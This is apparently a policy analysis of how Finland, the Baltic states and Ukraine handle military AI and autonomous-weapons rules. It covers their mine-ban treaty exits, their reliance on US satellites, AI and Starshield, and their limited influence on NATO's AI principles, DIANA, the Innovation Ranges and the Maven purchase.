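Finland has used the same reasoning to stay out of the cluster munitions ban. In September 2025 it told the treaty's members that it could not join because of its "specific security environment" and location. It said it had never used, made or exported cluster munitions, but it keeps a stock of them. Finland supports talks on limits to autonomous weapons but refuses limits on some weapons it already owns or wants back.

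### Why did Norway stay?

Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban, which shows that such a border does not force a country to leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and warned that weaker commitments would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway has less border to defend than Finland, though, and a longer record of promoting the treaty.

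Critics in Finland made a similar case. In *SaferGlobe's Draft Government Proposal to the Finnish Parliament (2025)*, a statement to parliament in May 2025, the Finnish think tank argued that leaving the convention would bring little military benefit because Finland had already filled the gap with other weapons, including hundreds of thousands of anti-tank mines. It added that loitering drones could do a similar job to anti-personnel mines while letting soldiers control the explosion. SaferGlobe also warned that Finnish arms makers could lose sales, because the convention forbids its members to help anyone with banned activities.

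One of SaferGlobe's arguments was that Finland would benefit in a war if Russian mines on its soil were clearly illegitimate, and that leaving the convention would make them easier to justify. This is a reasonable point about diplomatic support, but staying in would offer little military protection. Russia is not a member of the convention and has mined large parts of Ukraine, and SaferGlobe accepted that Russia would probably use mines in Finland anyway.

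Working with allies was another concern, because the other Nordic countries, Germany and France all remain in the convention. Their soldiers could not help Finnish troops lay mines, and joint exercises might have to leave mines out. A similar problem could arise with autonomous weapons if some NATO members joined a strict treaty and others stayed out.

### Can a state suspend a ban during a war?

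SaferGlobe pointed out that Ukraine was still in the mine ban treaty and received help with clearance as a member. About six weeks later, on 29 June 2025, President Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the treaty, calling withdrawal a necessary response to Russian tactics.

Ukraine, however, could not leave the convention while it was at war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but a state that is in an armed conflict when the six months end remains bound until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the UN that it was suspending the convention's operation, a step the convention does not provide for.

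Several other members objected. The convention forbids reservations, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. If a state at war could suspend this promise, the rule against leaving during a war would have no purpose.

The general law of treaties allows a state to suspend an agreement after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. A full-scale invasion is a fundamental change, but the governments that wrote this treaty clearly foresaw war, since they were banning a weapon of war and included a clause about leaving the treaty during one. Russia's conduct does not help Ukraine's legal case either, because Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot have broken it. The objections seem stronger in law, though they have had little practical effect on a government fighting for its survival.

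### Why mines are an imperfect guide

Anti-personnel mines resemble simple autonomous weapons in that the soldiers who lay them do not choose the victims, but the political choices are quite different.

Estonia and the others were leaving an existing ban on a weapon whose uses every army knows. They could estimate what they would gain, but they had to accept the embarrassment of abandoning a commitment. No ban on autonomous weapons exists, so a government that dislikes the idea of one can abstain, say little and keep developing its drones, with much less political damage.

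The five states joined the mine ban when war with Russia seemed unlikely, and decided to leave it when war no longer did. If they joined a treaty on autonomous weapons, they would do so already believing that Russia might attack. This makes them less likely to sign, but it could also make them less likely to leave, because they would have considered before joining whether they could keep the treaty's rules in a war.

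Drones and mines can also replace each other to some extent. SaferGlobe argued that an army needs fewer mines if it can block a road with drones, but such an army would find it harder to accept limits on those drones. Finland's exit from the mine ban could therefore, in principle, make it slightly easier for the country to accept limits on autonomous weapons, though no Finnish official appears to have made that argument.

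### What the exits suggest about a future treaty

The mine ban treaty does not let a state leave while it is at war. This rule was meant to keep the ban in force when it matters most, but it also gives a state that fears an attack a reason to leave early. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states all left while they were at peace, whereas Ukraine was still a member when Russia attacked and then had no lawful way to leave.

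The notice period makes this worse for countries that may have little warning. Russia's second build-up of troops near Ukraine became widely known around the start of November 2021, less than four months before the invasion. A country that gave notice after a similar warning would still be bound when the attack came, and the wartime rule would then keep it bound.

A new protocol to the CCW would have a longer notice period than the mine ban unless its drafters chose otherwise. Under Article 9 of the CCW, a state must wait a year after giving notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound. But unlike the mine ban, the CCW does not require a state to follow a protocol when fighting an enemy that has not joined it. If Russia stayed outside the protocol, Estonia would therefore have less reason to leave before a war with it.

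This safeguard helps only if an army is allowed to prepare in peacetime. The mine ban covers production and stockpiling as well as use, so a member cannot keep mines in reserve in case a non-member attacks. If a protocol on autonomous weapons limited only their use, a frontline state could build them, test them and train with them without breaking it. The elements that the Geneva group adopted in September 2026 no longer cover design and development. A protocol based on them would be easier for frontline states to remain in, but it would do less to prevent an arms race.

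Negotiators could instead allow a state to leave the treaty quickly if a non-member attacked it. This would answer the complaint that a treaty binds only the defender, and might persuade hesitant governments to join. But the limits could then disappear just when civilians most needed them. As a compromise, negotiators could let an attacked state set aside limits on weapons that target tanks or artillery, but never a ban on weapons that target people, because mistakes with those weapons would harm the defender's own population whatever the enemy did.

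The CCW parties are not yet negotiating withdrawal terms, because they have not agreed that the result will be binding. A political declaration would not need a withdrawal clause. Easier withdrawal would probably not satisfy Estonia if its government still agrees with Idarand that existing law is sufficient. Finland has said it would accept a treaty but has just shown that it is willing to leave one, so easier withdrawal could matter more to it.

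## How does reliance on allies shape their choices?

Reliance on allies affects what the frontline states can buy and keep running more than it affects how they vote on autonomous weapons. All five depend on larger partners for troops, deterrence, money, weapons, AI models, computing, satellites and data links. An ally can withdraw some of these much faster than others. If the United States withdrew its support, satellite links and missile warnings could stop the same night, but missiles already in an Estonian depot would still work.

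### Troops, money and weapons

The Baltic states have no fighter jets of their own, so other NATO members take turns guarding their airspace. When Ukrainian drones strayed into the region in 2026, Romanian jets based in Lithuania shot some of them down, according to an Associated Press report in BreakingNews.ie's *Zelensky says Ukraine ready to share drone tech*.

Small frontline states depend most on the United States for deterrence. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) describes how Washington began in 2026 to reduce its troops in Europe and the forces it would assign to NATO in a crisis, and ordered a review of what else it could withdraw. European officers are taking over all three of NATO's joint force commands, but NATO's top commander in Europe has been an American since 1951. The Baltic governments therefore have reason to avoid quarrelling with Washington and to buy weapons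 that need few soldiers.

Ukraine is the clearest case of dependence on allies for money and weapons. European governments pay for American arms for Ukraine, but Washington still decides whether to sell them. In October 2026 the Trump administration warned that it could suspend these purchases and intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped its deep strikes on Russian energy sites, according to two European officials cited by CNN (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). Ukraine also waited nearly a month that autumn for American approval of missiles for its Patriot air-defence systems (Lastovyria, *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different*, 2026).

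Finland's dependence is less immediate, but it will last for decades. Its air force will consist of American F-35 jets, which need American spare parts and software updates.

### AI models and computing

The United States and China dominate the most advanced AI, cloud computing and chips, according to *Tech tightrope. Elements for a positive transatlantic agenda* (Blockmans, 2026). A state that fears Russia is unlikely to build its command systems on Chinese services, so its options are mostly American. Ukraine has used software from the American company Palantir to help plan strikes deep inside Russia, and NATO has bought the company's Maven system.

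Frontline states depend on American AI more for advising people on what to hit than for steering weapons. Terminal guidance, which steers a drone during its final approach to a target, runs on a small, cheap computer inside the drone, and Ukrainian companies write the software themselves. Software that sorts thousands of reports for a commander may need much larger models and the data centres to run them.

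Chips are harder to control than services because Washington can order a company to end a cloud contract but cannot easily recall a computer already inside a drone. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia.

### Satellites and data links

The most serious case so far concerns Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. Ukrainian pilots use it to fly interceptors into jet-powered attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to about 200 km behind the front, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026).

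On the night of 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's satellite connection without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). Sources also told Reuters that the order came from the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). After the change, the connection dropped when a drone flew faster than about 160 km/h, half the usual speed of some of Ukraine's most-used models. At that speed, a flight to a target 200 km away takes 75 minutes instead of about 38, which gives Russian air defences twice as long to react. The limit may affect interceptors more, since Russia's Geran-5 jet drone can fly at up to 600 km/h, according to Katola's *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (2026).

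SpaceX eventually restored the service, but complaints resumed in November, Altman (2026) reported in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*. One Ukrainian official said every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the new cap. Senior officials told the *Financial Times* they saw the cap as pressure during peace talks, according to Katola. SpaceX denied any change. Its owner, Elon Musk, has said the US government decides how Ukraine may use Starshield.

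The evidence for a cap in October is strong because it comes from American as well as Ukrainian sources. The evidence for November comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, whose account SpaceX disputes. The damage is also uncertain. The newsletter that carried Lastovyria's article reported that Ukraine's drone interception rate fell only slightly during the October slowdown, so many interceptors probably did not need Starshield.

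Ukraine also received no early warning of ballistic missiles on several nights that month. American satellites normally detect the launches, and no European system can replace them. *Uncertainty Over US Intelligence To Ukraine As Russia Pounds Kyiv* (Raufoglu) reports that Trump said Washington was still sharing intelligence. American officials blamed weather and technical problems. *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials believed the United States had stopped sharing some key intelligence. Fix and Fiott also treat the suspension as fact. Washington had openly confirmed an earlier pause, in March 2025. A state that relies on an ally's satellites may not be able to tell whether the ally has cut it off or a system has failed.

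The other four states would probably face a similar problem in a war. Europeans still depend heavily on the United States for command, intelligence and surveillance, according to *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026), a study by the EU's security research institute (EUISS).

Dependence on an ally's satellite link pushes a defender towards autonomy, much as jamming does. A drone that can navigate and finish an attack by itself keeps working when the ally restricts the link. If Washington uses Starshield to pressure Ukraine, it also gives Ukraine a reason to build weapons that no operator can call back. Onboard software is only a partial substitute for the link, because a pilot still needs one to see and choose the target.

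### Washington now puts speed first

NATO's shared approach to responsible AI rested on American leadership (ICDS, *Europeanising NATO*, November 2026). The United States promoted international norms for military AI, and allies on both sides of the Atlantic began to agree on common principles. European governments assumed that American policy and the American weapons they bought would comply with those principles.

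The brief concludes that the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's approach. The administration wants speed and rejects regulatory constraints, while European governments focus on making military AI safe, transparent and accountable.

The Pentagon set out its new priorities in an "AI Acceleration Strategy" in January 2026. Creutz reports that the strategy aims to secure American dominance in military AI by promoting innovation and removing bureaucratic hurdles, and to create an "AI-first" fighting force.

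On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some Biden-era restrictions, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. He also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The 2023 version of that directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An update could weaken this standard or only speed up approvals.

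After the strategy but before the memorandum, the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, a leading American AI company that refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon ended their cooperation. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk.

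Creutz sees the episode as a sign that the administration resists binding limits on military AI. The government may also have objected to a private company setting any limits at all. The memorandum NSPM-11 addresses company-set limits for every supplier. According to Constantin, it bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, reports that companies also need prior approval to alter those models. A company can still decline to sell, but the memorandum leaves suppliers little room to enforce their conditions after deployment, whatever happens to Anthropic's designation.

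The frontline states fit only partly on the European side of this split. Estonia and Finland want something like American speed, but they also promise that humans will decide on lethal force.

### What American policy means for a small buyer

The January strategy could bring new software to allies sooner. But a small buyer relies on the seller's testing, and Estonia has only a few experts who could repeat it. If the Pentagon drops some checks to save time, Estonia must do them itself or accept the risk. Estonia also cannot substitute American approval for its own legal review, because it is a party to the First Additional Protocol, which requires such reviews. Latvia, Lithuania and Finland are also parties, but the United States is not.

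NSPM-11's ban on disabling deployed models protects American forces. An ally would benefit only if its own contract gave it the same protection. Even then, the ban would not restrain the US government, which Ukrainians blame for the Starshield limits. NSPM-11's rule on changing models could also delay repairs. If a company found that its software mistook ambulances for military trucks, it might have to wait for American approval before correcting the version that American forces use. A Lithuanian unit with the same software would then have to wait too or use a different version from American forces.

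The Anthropic dispute is awkward for Estonia because the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons resembles Estonian policy. Buying from a supplier with such conditions would give Estonia an extra safeguard, but it would also let a foreign company decide what Estonian soldiers may do during an invasion, which few defence ministries on Russia's border would want. The dispute also creates a practical risk for buyers, because if an American contractor has to replace the model inside a product, an ally that has already tested the old model must repeat its tests on the new one.

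Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has made its members' machines work together without settling who may authorise them to kill. Suppose American and Estonian units share a network of sensors and drones in Estonia, but American rules let the software attack any tank in a set area while Estonian rules require a person to approve each attack. If the software proposes a strike faster than anyone can review it, it is unclear whose rule applies and who answers for a mistake.

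Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies deploy a shared system. This is sensible, but Estonia would first have to make its policy more precise. Software cannot apply the rule that a human makes the final decision until someone specifies whether launching a drone counts as that decision.

### European and Nordic-Baltic alternatives

ICDS wants European allies to build an entire European AI ecosystem and to be able to use military AI, including advanced models, without the United States. *The AI Storm* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CSDS, also recommends investing at every level of AI technology to reduce dependence, prioritising Europe's industrial strengths. It calls better financing for innovation essential.

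According to EUISS, Europe spends around half as much on defence as the United States and gets less fighting power for its money because of fragmentation. EU funds can help, but separate national programmes would still duplicate work.

NestAI is probably the most advanced European option for Finland and Estonia, and its European ownership makes it harder for the US government to cut off the software. But both countries' forces are still only trying it out, and a European model may well run on American-designed chips.

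Many European governments are weighing the benefits of working with the United States on defence technology against the risks of depending on it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*. Their wish to build industries at home discourages cooperation. The United States has put arms exports and its own factories ahead of developing weapons jointly with allies.

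Reliance on allies affects small states differently from large ones. France can hope to replace some American products with French ones. Latvia would mostly exchange an American supplier for a French or German one, and would still depend on another government's export decisions. Having several suppliers would be safer, but Latvia would then have to connect and test more systems with the same small staff.

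Together, the five Nordic and three Baltic countries have about 34 million people, enough to share the cost of testing and training that none of the Baltic states could easily afford alone. They also have similar terrain and the same likely enemy. Their cooperation on military AI has been modest so far, and a letter of intent between Finland and Estonia commits no money. In a war with Russia, all eight would also need the same interceptors and spare parts at the same time.

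### Ukraine as a supplier

On 9 June 2026, President Zelensky told Nordic and Baltic leaders in Tallinn that Ukraine was ready to share its drone technology with them. Ukrainian officials had apologised for the stray Ukrainian drones, but there was still friction over them when he visited. Estonian Prime Minister Michal called for more joint production with Ukraine and for Europe to move faster (Osmanqizi, 2026, *Ukraine's Battlefield Lessons Are Strengthening Europe, Estonian PM Says*). Estonia and Ukraine signed their drone agreement the following month.

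Ukraine can offer its neighbours combat-tested drones and labelled footage of Russian equipment, which American companies mostly cannot. If the Baltic states got access to this footage on the same terms as British companies, they could train recognition models without spending years collecting their own data. Russian tanks look much the same in Latvia as in Donetsk, but developers would still have to test the models in Baltic forests and snow.

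The relationship is also more equal than the one with Washington. Ukraine needs its neighbours' money, factories and diplomatic support, so it would lose a good deal by suddenly cutting them off.

But Ukraine needs most of the weapons it makes. If Russia attacked Estonia while still fighting in Ukraine, Ukrainian factories would probably supply their own army first. Buying Ukrainian drones does not fully remove dependence on Washington either, since some of them use SpaceX's Starshield satellite system. Ukraine is developing its own satellite communications, but according to Altman, even Ukrainian officials acknowledge that these will not come close to replacing SpaceX's.

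Joint production in Estonia would make deliveries more secure but would also expose the factories to sabotage. In late 2026 an arsonist attacked an Estonian drone maker. Estonia said Russian military intelligence had ordered the attack, but the Kremlin denied it. Estonia responded to the attack by closing its road crossings with Russia on 30 November for at least six months, according to ABC News' *US and NATO need to 'push' Putin* (2026).

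Buyers would also have to check whether the software fits their own rules. Some Ukrainian products need only a small change to attack without a pilot's confirmation. An Estonian officer would have to know whether a product has that function, who can switch it on and whether an update could activate it by accident.

### Do they follow Washington on rules?

The United States changed its position at the UN in 2025. If dependence on the United States determined these states' votes, they should have moved in the same direction. The table compares the votes, and "probably yes" again means no opposition or abstention.

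| Text or question | United States | Baltic states | Finland | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 political declaration on military AI | launched it | endorsed it | endorsed it | endorsed it |
| 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons | yes | probably yes | probably yes | probably yes |
| 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons | yes | abstained | yes | abstained |
| 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons | no | probably yes | probably yes | probably yes |
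| 2025 resolution on military AI in general | no | probably yes | probably yes | probably yes |
| 2026 committee text on autonomous weapons | no | not against | not against | not against |
| A binding treaty | opposed | Estonia opposed, others unclear | would accept one | unclear |

Before 2025, the United States and the frontline states held fairly similar positions. They supported political commitments on military AI, and neither the United States nor Estonia wanted a treaty. But when the United States switched to voting no, none of the five frontline states did the same.

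The United States has also moved further from Finland, which joined the call for negotiations in 2025. In May 2026, Creutz considered it unclear whether the United States had moved closer to Russia, which rejects even non-binding rules. In November, the United States and Russia both opposed a stronger mandate for the Geneva talks.

Dependence may still affect these states' choices despite their votes. The votes carried little risk because the resolutions are not binding, and Washington may never have asked its allies to change them. Dependence may also encourage silence. Estonian Foreign Minister Margus Tsahkna told ABC News that the United States was "very important" for Europe and that Zelensky wanted to keep it engaged. A government that wants to keep the United States engaged has a reason not to criticise American AI policy in public, even if it votes differently.

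Estonia's objection to a treaty is the strongest case of agreement with Washington, but Estonia could easily have reached the same view without any American influence. The reasons Idarand gave in 2023 came largely from Estonia's own situation, and Estonia still objected in 2026, after American policy had changed a great deal.

Pressure from allies would leave different evidence, such as a threat, a request, or a sudden change of position after either. Such evidence exists for Ukraine's strikes on Russian refineries. Besides CNN's report, *The Washington Post* cited a source who said Washington would immediately end all intelligence sharing if the strikes continued, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026). No such evidence has become public about rules on autonomous weapons.

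Ukraine's response also shows the limits of such pressure. It refused to halt the strikes, Lastovyria reported, although it relied on American missile warnings every night. But Ukraine regarded those strikes as important to its survival. It might give way much more easily on a UN vote, where it would lose little by conceding.

Even if these states broke with Washington, they would not necessarily adopt a single European position. EU members agree that humans must oversee autonomous weapons but differ over legal instruments and how much autonomy to tolerate, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*. Estonia and Finland are one example.

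American policy is more likely to affect the frontline states through the equipment they buy than through their diplomats. If the Pentagon loosens its directive, American manufacturers may design weapons around the new standard. Lithuania could still require a person to approve each attack, but only if the product has a setting for this and the contract lets Lithuania control it. A small customer can ask for such terms before it signs, but it has much less leverage once its units have trained on the system.

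## How much influence do they have on NATO's AI policy?

The frontline states have helped shape how NATO tests drones and which problems it pays companies to solve, but there is little public evidence that they have shaped its rules on military AI. NATO decides by consensus, so Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland could each block a text they disliked, while Ukraine, as a non-member, could not. But vetoes and veto threats rarely become public, and NATO does not publish its negotiating drafts.

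### What would count as influence

A state has influenced NATO's policy if it pushed for a change to a text, a budget or an institution, the change followed, and some evidence links the two. The evidence is needed because NATO might have made the change anyway.

Small members can change what NATO does. The alliance began guarding Baltic airspace in 2004 as temporary support and made it permanent in 2012, after the Baltic states had campaigned for years, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Baltic (R)evolution in Military Affairs*. The same article credits the three states as the main initiators of NATO-accredited centres on cyber defence in Estonia, energy security in Lithuania and strategic communications in Latvia.

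Hosting a NATO office or receiving NATO's praise is weaker evidence of influence. When NATO's innovation programme DIANA opened its Tallinn office in 2024, its managing director praised Estonia's "extraordinary track record of innovation" (NATO, *DIANA opens new Regional Hub in Estonia, showcases new cutting-edge innovations*, 2024). The compliment may help explain why DIANA is in Tallinn, but it does not show that Estonia changed any NATO policy.

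### The AI strategy and its six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO set out to speed up the use of AI, make members' systems work together, protect them from interference and ensure responsible use. NATO based the last aim on six principles similar to five that the US Department of Defense had adopted in 2020.

| NATO principle | What members commit to | American counterpart |
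|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | follow national and international law, including IHL | none |
| Responsibility and accountability | use AI with judgement and care, and keep humans clearly responsible | responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | make AI understandable enough for people to review it | traceable |
| Reliability | define each system's uses and test it for them throughout its life | reliable |
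| Governability | be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | governable |
| Bias mitigation | take active steps to reduce unintended bias in software and data | equitable |

The NATO principles "strongly reflect" the American ones, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). Some of the wording is nearly identical. For example, both texts call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and require testing across a system's entire life cycle. Since the American text came first, the overlap is strong evidence of American influence.

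Nothing similar links the principles to a frontline state. Estonia published its first defence AI strategy in 2025, so NATO had no Estonian strategy to borrow from in 2021. Finland had published guidelines on defence AI in 2020 but did not join NATO until 2023. Edward Hunter Christie, a former deputy head of NATO's innovation unit, was the lead consultant for NATO's strategy, according to Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Edward Hunter Christie* (2021). The Baltic governments may have changed the draft during negotiations, but no public record shows it.

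The principles are a political commitment. The strategy calls them a "baseline for Allies", leaves members' existing legal obligations unchanged, and provides for no inspections or penalties. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, told Defence and Security that the alliance had to ensure the principles "don't just remain nice words on paper".

NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help members put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022). The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023, but NATO's published timeline of its technology policy does not list a finished one. A standard would help a small buyer such as Estonia check suppliers' claims.

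NATO's principles do not specify whether a person must approve each attack, so Estonia's promise that a human will make the final decision on lethal force may go further. NATO's research organisation published a study of meaningful human control in January 2026, which GovConExec summarised, but the study's findings are not binding on any government.

NATO's text is stronger than the Geneva group's final report in one respect, because it still includes explainability, traceability and reliability. As NATO members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland have already accepted, at the political level, some of what was cut from the Geneva text.

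### From principles to speed

In July 2024, NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy that kept the six principles and added generative AI, which produces text, computer code and images. NATO said it was vital to use such technology "as soon as possible" where it applied. It also called for a network of places to test military AI, and for measurable steps to include AI in the alliance's defence planning. That planning process may have more practical effect than the principles, because NATO uses it to set military goals for each member and review its progress.

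The next change, NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), was about procurement. Under it, members should generally take no more than 24 months to identify a need, buy a new product and bring it into service. They should spend about three months of that on market research and complete testing and integration within 12 months of finding a possible product. Governments should accept more risk in buying but must still follow the principles of responsible use. Members remain responsible for carrying out the plan.

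In *The Ankara Summit Declaration* of July 2026, NATO leaders said they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and "adopting powerful AI models". Neither the declaration nor the longer Innovation Scale-Up Package they endorsed at the summit mentions the principles. The omission did not repeal them, and a short declaration leaves out a great deal, but NATO's public emphasis has moved towards speed, as American policy has.

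The change suits Estonia, which also wants faster adoption, but Estonia did not necessarily cause it. Whether allies can succeed in "adopting powerful AI models" also depends partly on the United States. Shortly before the summit, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

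### The cyber defence centre in Tallinn

The Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) is the best example of an Estonian idea that became a NATO-accredited institution. Estonia proposed it in 2004, the year it joined the alliance, and NATO approved the concept in 2006. Interest grew after cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, and seven countries, including all three Baltic states, founded the centre in 2008, according to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*. It now has 39 members, including Ukraine.

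The centre does research, trains people and runs Locked Shields, a large annual exercise in which teams defend computer systems against live attacks. Since 2018 it has also coordinated cyber defence training for all NATO bodies. But it is outside NATO's command structure, and its members fund and staff it, so its publications are not NATO policy.

Its best-known work is the *Tallinn Manual*, in which independent legal experts explain how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first edition appeared in 2013 and a much broader one in 2017, and legal advisers from nearly 50 states took part in the process. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Europe case study from a project commissioned by Microsoft, concludes that the manual gave Estonia a voice in creating global norms for cyberspace. This seems fair, although the experts did not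 write on Estonia's behalf and the manual is not legally binding.

The manual starts from the premise that lawyers can apply existing law to weapons the law's drafters never imagined, and it may have encouraged this view of new technology. Idarand takes the same view of autonomous weapons. However, there is no evidence that the centre gave NATO this view of AI.

The direct work on AI by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn has had less effect. For the centre, Gray and Ertan (2021) surveyed NATO members' strategies and use of the technology in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in the Military*. The survey came out in December, about two months after ministers had endorsed NATO's own AI strategy. It was useful to governments that wanted to compare their plans with others', but it was not the source of the strategy's principles.

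### DIANA and the test ranges

DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, runs competitions for young companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Winners receive support, specialist advice and access to test centres. NATO leaders agreed to create DIANA in 2021 as part of Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg's reform agenda, a few months after a group of twelve outside experts recommended a network of innovation centres.

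Estonia's documented role was a successful joint bid with Britain to host the headquarters of DIANA, NATO's defence innovation body, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial’s White City campus named as location for NATO innovation headquarters*. The main office is in London. Estonia has a regional office in Tallinn and an accelerator run by science and start-up centres in Tallinn and Tartu. The accelerator works on AI, cyber technology and robotics, among other fields, according to NATO DIANA (2025).

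Nine of the 44 companies selected for DIANA's pilot year developed their ideas in Estonia, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *NATO DIANA Regional Hub opened in Tallinn* (2024). That is a fifth of the companies, in a country with about one in 700 of NATO's people. Hosting them brings Estonia contacts and perhaps investment, but it is very different from deciding what NATO allows its members to do with the products.

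DIANA could become more important to AI policy through testing. Under the revised strategy, testing facilities must be able to determine whether members can use an AI system safely and in line with the principles, and DIANA's test centres have a role in this. Someone has to define "reliable" in terms that can be tested, such as how often software may mistake a tractor for a tank. If Estonian specialists helped to write such tests and other members adopted them, Estonia would influence what the principles mean in practice. But DIANA had 182 test centres in 28 countries in 2024, so Estonia would be only one of many countries involved.

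The frontline states have a stronger claim to influence over NATO's Innovation Ranges, permanent sites where companies and soldiers test new products in realistic conditions. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland and Latvia were among the six countries that signed a letter of intent to set up the network, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026). Finland's range, which specialises in communications, held the network's first event that December. Latvia's range tests uncrewed systems and began its first testing campaign in March 2026.

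These states helped create an institution and now run parts of it. It is less clear whether they proposed it first, because NATO leaders endorsed the plan for the ranges at the same summit where the six countries signed their letter. The ranges also mainly test whether a product works, so a drone could pass every test of flight under jamming even if no one has decided whether it may attack a target that no person chose.

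### What NATO learns from Ukraine

Ukraine has no vote in NATO, but it has the knowledge of drone warfare that members most want. To draw on this knowledge, the alliance created the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC) in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study the war and use the findings to improve training for both NATO and Ukraine. For example, the centre has worked on defences against glide bombs and fibre-optic drones.

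NATO's defence ministers agreed to set up JATEC in February 2024, and it opened a year later. Poland offered to host it, but it is unclear from public information which government first proposed it. Its effect on AI policy is also hard to find. NATO had already revised its AI strategy before the centre opened, and its leaders did not mention JATEC in the declaration or the Scale-Up Package they adopted in Ankara.

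There is better evidence of Ukrainian influence on NATO's spending and priorities. In November 2025 NATO and Ukraine started UNITE – Brave NATO, a jointly funded programme of up to €50 million for technology that Ukraine's forces urgently need. The first competition offered €10 million in contracts for air defence and ways to stop drones. In October 2026 DIANA and Ukraine signed an agreement that NATO (2026) says will create opportunities to develop and test technology together.

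In its Scale-Up Package, NATO (2026) promised to use lessons from Ukraine to update its list of military needs for industry. The first list covers large land forces, air and missile defence, long-range strikes, medical evacuation and logistics. Ukraine has recent experience in all five areas, and companies that want NATO contracts will probably design their products around them.

Ukraine has an unusual kind of influence because it did not have to win a negotiation. Other armies watched what it did and wanted to learn from it. They will not necessarily copy its policies on human control, which it has hardly published. For example, a NATO army could learn from Ukrainian crews how to keep a drone flying under jamming and still require a person to choose every target.

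### Drone defence on the eastern flank

NATO's eastern members have pressed for stronger drone defence for years. In May 2024 the three Baltic states, Finland, Poland and Norway announced plans for a "drone wall" along their borders, which later became mainly an EU project. After the Russian drone incursion of September 2025, Poland asked for formal consultations with its allies, and within days NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation that moved more aircraft and air defences to the region. The incursion and Poland's request clearly contributed to the decision to launch it, although Poland is not one of the five states compared here.

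In Ankara, NATO leaders announced Drone Edge, an initiative to invest more than $40 billion over five years in stopping drones. It also aims to have five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. On 5 November, NATO opened a marketplace under the initiative to help members buy counter-drone systems faster (NATO, 2026).

The money is a large change in the area where the eastern members had asked for more. But all of Europe had seen what drones did in Ukraine, so other members had their own reasons to agree. According to Polskie Radio, Polish defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz said he had briefed his counterparts on San, Poland's counter-drone programme. Such briefings may well help persuade allies, but this one does not show who proposed Drone Edge or who insisted on its size.

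The plan most closely tied to AI, the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line, came from General Christopher Donahue, the US Army's commander in Europe, who presented it in July 2025. It would link sensors and weapons from several countries through shared data, beginning in the Baltic region. The Baltic states had already started to build their own line of bunkers and obstacles along the border. The threat they face and their territory shaped the plan, but it was to use an American data system, Maven.

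### How NATO bought Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of forces on one screen. It helps staff find possible targets, plan operations and decide faster. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI.

A NATO agency completed the purchase in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said it had taken six months from defining the requirement to buying the system, one of the fastest purchases in its history. It did not publish the price.

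NATO's decision to buy Maven probably mattered more to its everyday use of AI than any of the principles. Officers who plan with Maven learn how it presents a battle, and members that want to share data with them have a reason to adopt compatible formats or buy the same product. Estonia has placed its army division under a multinational NATO headquarters in Poland. If that headquarters relies on Maven, Estonian units could receive orders based on its analysis even if their own government has not bought it.

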